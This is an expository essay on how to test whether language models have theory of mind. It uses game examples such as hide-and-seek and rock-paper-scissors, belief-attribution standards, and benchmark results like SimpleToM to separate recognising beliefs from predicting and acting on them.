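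An agent playing hide-and-seek might rely on a pattern in the seeker's past moves, such as "the seeker has looked left every time", or on a forecast, such as "the seeker will look left next". Or it might represent what the seeker believes and wants, such as "the seeker expects me on the left and wants to find me". An agent can derive the same forecast from the pattern or from the seeker's beliefs and desires, so a correct forecast doesn't show which one it used.

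Take a seeker that looks wherever the agent has hidden more often so far, and looks left when the counts are equal.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent hides | L | L | R | L | L | R | R | R | R | ? |
| Seeker looks | L | L | L | L | L | L | L | L | L | R |

In round 6, an agent that counts the seeker's moves finds that all five were left and hides on the right. An agent that thinks about the seeker's expectations also hides on the right, but because it has hidden on the left four times out of five and the seeker probably expects it there again. The two agents' moves also match in rounds 7 and 8.

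The two agents choose differently in round 10. The seeker has looked left in all nine previous rounds, so the counting agent hides on the right, where the seeker finds it. The other agent notices that it has hidden on the right five times and on the left four, concludes that the seeker now expects it on the right, and hides on the left.

Even this doesn't show that the successful agent represents a belief. The rule "hide where I have hidden less often" gives the same choices in rounds 6, 7, 8 and 10 without referring to the seeker. It works because this seeker forms its belief by counting, so a count of the agent's own moves tracks what the seeker believes.

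Xie and colleagues used such counts as baselines. In a pilot with six recorded games, GPT-5.4's written estimates of what its opponent expected were typically off by about 0.17. Estimates from counting the agent's own past moves were off by about 0.12. To show that an agent does more than count, an experimenter has to change what the seeker expects without adding any moves to the record.

### Four standards for attributing a belief

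*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for treating something inside a language model as a belief. A model can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree. The requirements are meant for beliefs about any subject, so they also apply to beliefs about an opponent.

| Standard | Requirement | Example in hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The beliefs are mostly true where the model should know the answer | The agent's estimates are close to what the seeker really expects |
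| Coherence | The beliefs fit together and stay the same when the wording changes | "The seeker expects me on the left" and "the seeker doesn't expect me on the right" get the same probability |
| Uniformity | One way of reading the beliefs works across subjects | A probe for the opponent's expectations also works in poker |
| Use | The model uses the beliefs as beliefs when it produces its output | The hider avoids the side where the seeker expects it |

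High accuracy doesn't prove that a probe detects what it was trained to detect. Earlier researchers had trained probes that distinguished true statements from false ones with over 80% accuracy on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently detected something that only coincided with truth in the original sentences. Similarly, a probe that seems to detect "the seeker expects me on the left" might instead be detecting "I have mostly hidden on the left".

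Editing a belief mainly shows what the agent does with it. It does not show whether the agent's own beliefs are accurate or whether it would state the same belief if the question were worded differently. Testing whether the agent uses its beliefs uniformly would require several games.

To count as using its beliefs, a model must also do more than change its move. Herrmann and Levinstein expect it to do better, in general, when its beliefs change from false to true. GPT-5.4 passed this test in hide-and-seek, where it was better at using supplied beliefs than at inferring them. The trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B failed because they chose equally well with true and false beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that use is hard to test when nobody knows a model's goals, since a model that aims to deceive also benefits from true beliefs but produces different text. Use is easier to test in games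 because the prompt states the payoffs.

An agent could meet all four standards without modelling a mind. Its forecast that the seeker will look left could be accurate, coherent, uniform and well used, but it would still be only a belief about a move. Theory of mind requires a belief about what the seeker thinks or wants, and the standards don't test for that.

### Is successful prediction enough?

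The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. On a view like his, a hider models the seeker's mind if we can predict the hider's moves by assuming it has a belief about what the seeker expects.

The best argument for this view is that we already treat people this way. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that explaining people by their beliefs and desires worked very well long before anyone could observe the brain. Riemer and colleagues add an argument from reinforcement learning, where programs that learn from rewards can express the same behaviours with or without an explicit model of their surroundings. They argue that if theory of mind is a capability, it makes little sense to define it by one way of achieving it.

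One objection to Dennett's view is that success in a few rounds is too easy. If we assumed that the counting agent understood the seeker, we would predict its moves correctly in rounds 6 to 8 but wrongly in round 10. A defender of the view can accept this and require successful prediction across a wide range of situations, including ones that an experimenter has altered.

Uncertainty about goals is harder to deal with. In the stag hunt, a selfish hunter who trusts its partner and a generous one who doesn't may both choose Stag, so the move alone doesn't reveal the belief. An experimenter can pay people for accurate forecasts, but a language model can't receive the money and may not care about it. For such reasons, Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in language models.

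On the opposing view, an agent models a mind only if it contains a particular kind of process, such as an internal state that represents the seeker's expectation and helps produce the forecast. The best argument for this view uses a lookup table. Over ten rounds of hide-and-seek, a player can face 1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4⁹ = 349,525 different histories. A program could store a good move for each one and play exactly like an agent that reasons about the seeker. But the program would work out nothing about the seeker during play, and it would have no move for an eleventh round. Knowing the process therefore helps us predict what an agent will do in untested situations.

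A strict requirement could exclude people too, because nobody has settled which process they use. Lookup tables are feasible only for tiny games, so a system that copes with many new games and opponents must be doing something more general than looking up stored answers, even if no single internal state represents the opponent's belief. Herrmann and Levinstein allow for this possibility, writing that a model that tracks the truth piecemeal has beliefs in some sense but no single belief-like representation.

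Sobotka and colleagues avoid the dispute by using "belief" as game theorists do, to mean an estimate of a hidden quantity that is relevant to choosing a move. They note that this meaning need not match the one in philosophy of mind. Most of the quantities they decoded, such as an opponent's card or its probability of choosing A, are not mental states. The closest to a mental state was the opponent's type in the version where types differed only in their payoffs, so that the type amounted to what the opponent wanted.

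### Predicting others and adapting to them

Riemer and colleagues call the ability to predict others *literal theory of mind*. It includes answering questions about what they believe or will do. *Functional theory of mind* is the ability to adapt to them, which Riemer and colleagues measure by regret:

functional regret = total payoff of the best possible play − total payoff of the agent's play

The best possible play here means the best play against that particular partner. The Llama-2 model that expected Rock but didn't play Paper had strong literal but weak functional theory of mind.

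Good functional scores don't require a model of a mind. Riemer and colleagues tested a simple program that learns which moves pay off and makes its predictions from a separate frequency count. Against partners that always made the same move in rock-paper-scissors, the program fell 0.083 points a round short of perfect play. Mixtral 8x7B, the best language model in that comparison, fell 0.542 short. Riemer and colleagues use "functional theory of mind" to describe behaviour, so they can accept that the program has it in this game.

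A poor functional score isn't clear evidence about whether a model understands minds either. When Riemer and colleagues told Llama 3 70B which move its partner was about to make, it still lost 0.238 points a round, or 0.153 when the prompt also stressed maximising its reward. The model didn't have to infer anything about its partner, only to pick the move that beats the one named. Riemer and colleagues attribute the losses to difficulty in reasoning over a long prompt.

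They also found the opposite pattern in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which reasons at length before answering. It lost only 0.074 points a round against the same kind of partner, but when asked to predict the partner's moves, it was right just 63.7% of the time. Best responses to those predictions would have lost 0.544 points a round, so its good play can't have come from following them. Against partners that reacted to its previous move, it lost 0.906 points a round, nearly as many as random play would.

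### Knowing what someone believes and predicting what they will do

Language models can also fail at an earlier step, between recognising a belief and forecasting an action. For *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) wrote 1,147 two-sentence stories with the help of language models and had people check them. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The researchers asked models whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and whether paying was reasonable.

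| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The models almost always answered correctly that the character didn't know the crucial fact, but they often predicted behaviour as if the character did. In a story about a venomous snake hidden in a toolbox, GPT-4o predicted that a neighbour would keep away and alert animal control, although the neighbour had seen only the closed box. The very low judgment scores may partly reflect the wording, because "reasonable" could mean sensible in light of all the facts.

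These failures differ from the one in rock-paper-scissors because the model never makes a move of its own in SimpleToM, so all three questions test literal theory of mind in Riemer and colleagues' sense. Together, the two sets of results show that an agent can recognise a belief without forecasting the action that follows from it, and can forecast an action without choosing the right reply.

Passing a classic belief test is weak evidence that a model will use the belief. In one study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 gave about 100% probability to the container where a character wrongly believed an object was. But it predicted behaviour correctly in fewer than two thirds of the SimpleToM stories.

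Results since then are mixed and come mostly from smaller models. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found that gpt-oss-20b answered 57.6% of SimpleToM's questions correctly overall but only 3.1% of those about judgment. *Jev-ToM* (2026) combines several benchmarks' questions that require a model to apply what it knows about a mental state. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 62.7% on these and DeepSeek V4-Flash 70.7%, compared with 65.6% for the much older GPT-3.5. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 92.0% on the questions from one benchmark, BigToM, so the gap depends heavily on the test. Neither study tested the largest models of 2026.

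### Telling the hider what the seeker expects

An experimenter can test the step from belief to action with a game of hide-and-seek. In one condition, the experimenter tells the hiding agent only that the seeker expects to find it on the left. If the agent treats this as the seeker's belief, it has to infer that the seeker will look left, and so hide on the right. In a comparison condition, the experimenter tells the agent that the seeker will look left. The agent should again hide on the right, but without having to infer the seeker's action.

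If an agent succeeds only when told the seeker's action, it can respond to a forecast but can't derive one from a belief. If it fails even when told the action, it has trouble with the payoffs or the rules, as Llama 3 did in rock-paper-scissors.

Xie and colleagues supplied GPT-5.4 with both kinds of information. The true probabilities of the opponent's next move reduced the average expected loss by 0.11 points per decision compared with the model's own forecasts. True beliefs produced a larger gain of 0.19 points, but the two comparisons have different starting points, so they don't show that beliefs were more useful than forecasts.

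An agent can also pass without reasoning about the seeker, by following the rule of avoiding whichever side the prompt mentions. Having the agent play both roles would expose this rule if the prompt gave a forecast, but not if it gave a belief, because then the agent should choose the side the opponent doesn't expect, whichever role it plays.

To test whether the agent is only following the rule, the experimenter can change what the seeker wants or add another layer of belief. In every row below, the agent is the hider and wins by staying hidden.

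| What the prompt tells the hider | Where the seeker looks | Best place to hide | Does avoiding the side mentioned work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seeker will look on the left | Left | Right | Yes |
| The seeker expects you on the left | Left | Right | Yes |
| The seeker expects you on the left and wants to avoid finding you | Right | Left | No |
| The seeker thinks that you expect it to look on the left | Right | Left | No |

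In the last row, the seeker thinks the hider will go right to avoid it, so the seeker looks on the right. The hider should therefore go left.

An agent could learn a longer rule that covers these cases too, such as reversing its choice for each extra layer of belief. The experimenter could then introduce a seeker that missed a message, or one that knows the left side is locked. Each addition would require another rule, unless the agent can work out what the seeker will do from the seeker's beliefs and goals. If an agent handled many new combinations without training on them, a supporter of Dennett's view would have good reason to say it models the seeker's mind. Someone who requires a particular internal process would still want to know how the agent did it.

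### Does the theory of mind belong to the model or the scaffold?

A scaffold that improves an agent's use of beliefs might give it a theory of mind, or it might only make explicit what the language model already has. Gu and colleagues found some support for the second possibility. Before asking what a character would do, they reminded the model of its own answer about what the character knew. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on behaviour rose from 67.0% to 96.9%, and its score on judgment from 24.9% to 84.1%. The reminder gave the model no new information about the character's mental state, which it had already worked out.

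However, the reminder is also a hint that the mental state matters, and recognising when it matters is part of having a theory of mind. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state raised Claude's behaviour score by only about 2 points. The reminder was also not enough for GPT-4o, which still scored only 42.2% on judgment with it.

Saxena and colleagues set out the same choice as two hypotheses. A model may lack some of the reasoning it needs, or it may have the relevant knowledge and fail to apply it. A reminder raised Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour score from 28.9% to 63.2%. Combining the reminder with training a small set of added weights on answered questions before each test question raised it to 69.7%. These gains show that the model can do better than its ordinary answers suggest, but Saxena and colleagues caution that the gains don't prove the model had the knowledge from the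 start.

Answered examples in the prompt raised Llama's behaviour score to 66.0% but lowered its judgment score from 26.2% to 14.0%. The model may have learned which kind of answer tends to be right for one type of question. If the examples had simply helped it apply its information about the characters, both scores should have risen.

A scaffold more plausibly *adds* an ability when its program does some of the inference, as in Hypothetical Minds and in the Werewolf games where a program supplied the list of suspects. But the opponent model it adds need not represent what the opponent thinks, since "always defect" describes a habit and "is a werewolf" describes a hidden role.

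Another view is that the claim should be about the whole system of model and scaffold. A poker player who keeps notes on rivals and reads them before betting knows those rivals' habits, even if some of the knowledge is on paper. An agent with a stored profile is similar. Experiments with scaffolds also measure the whole system's behaviour.

The objection is that this makes a theory of mind too easy to acquire, since anyone could attach an accurate database of opponents to a weak model. But Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement of use can also apply to the whole system, in which case the database would count only if the system used it to choose moves. The poker agents in *TriEx* stored fairly accurate aggressiveness scores for their opponents, but most of the models showed little sign that their moves depended on those scores.

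A claim about how an agent plays is best made about the whole system, and only that system. If a model passes the hide-and-seek tests only when a program tracks what the seeker expects, the result doesn't show that the model could pass them with another program. To find out what each part contributes, an experimenter would have to run the same model without the tracking program, and the same program with a different model.
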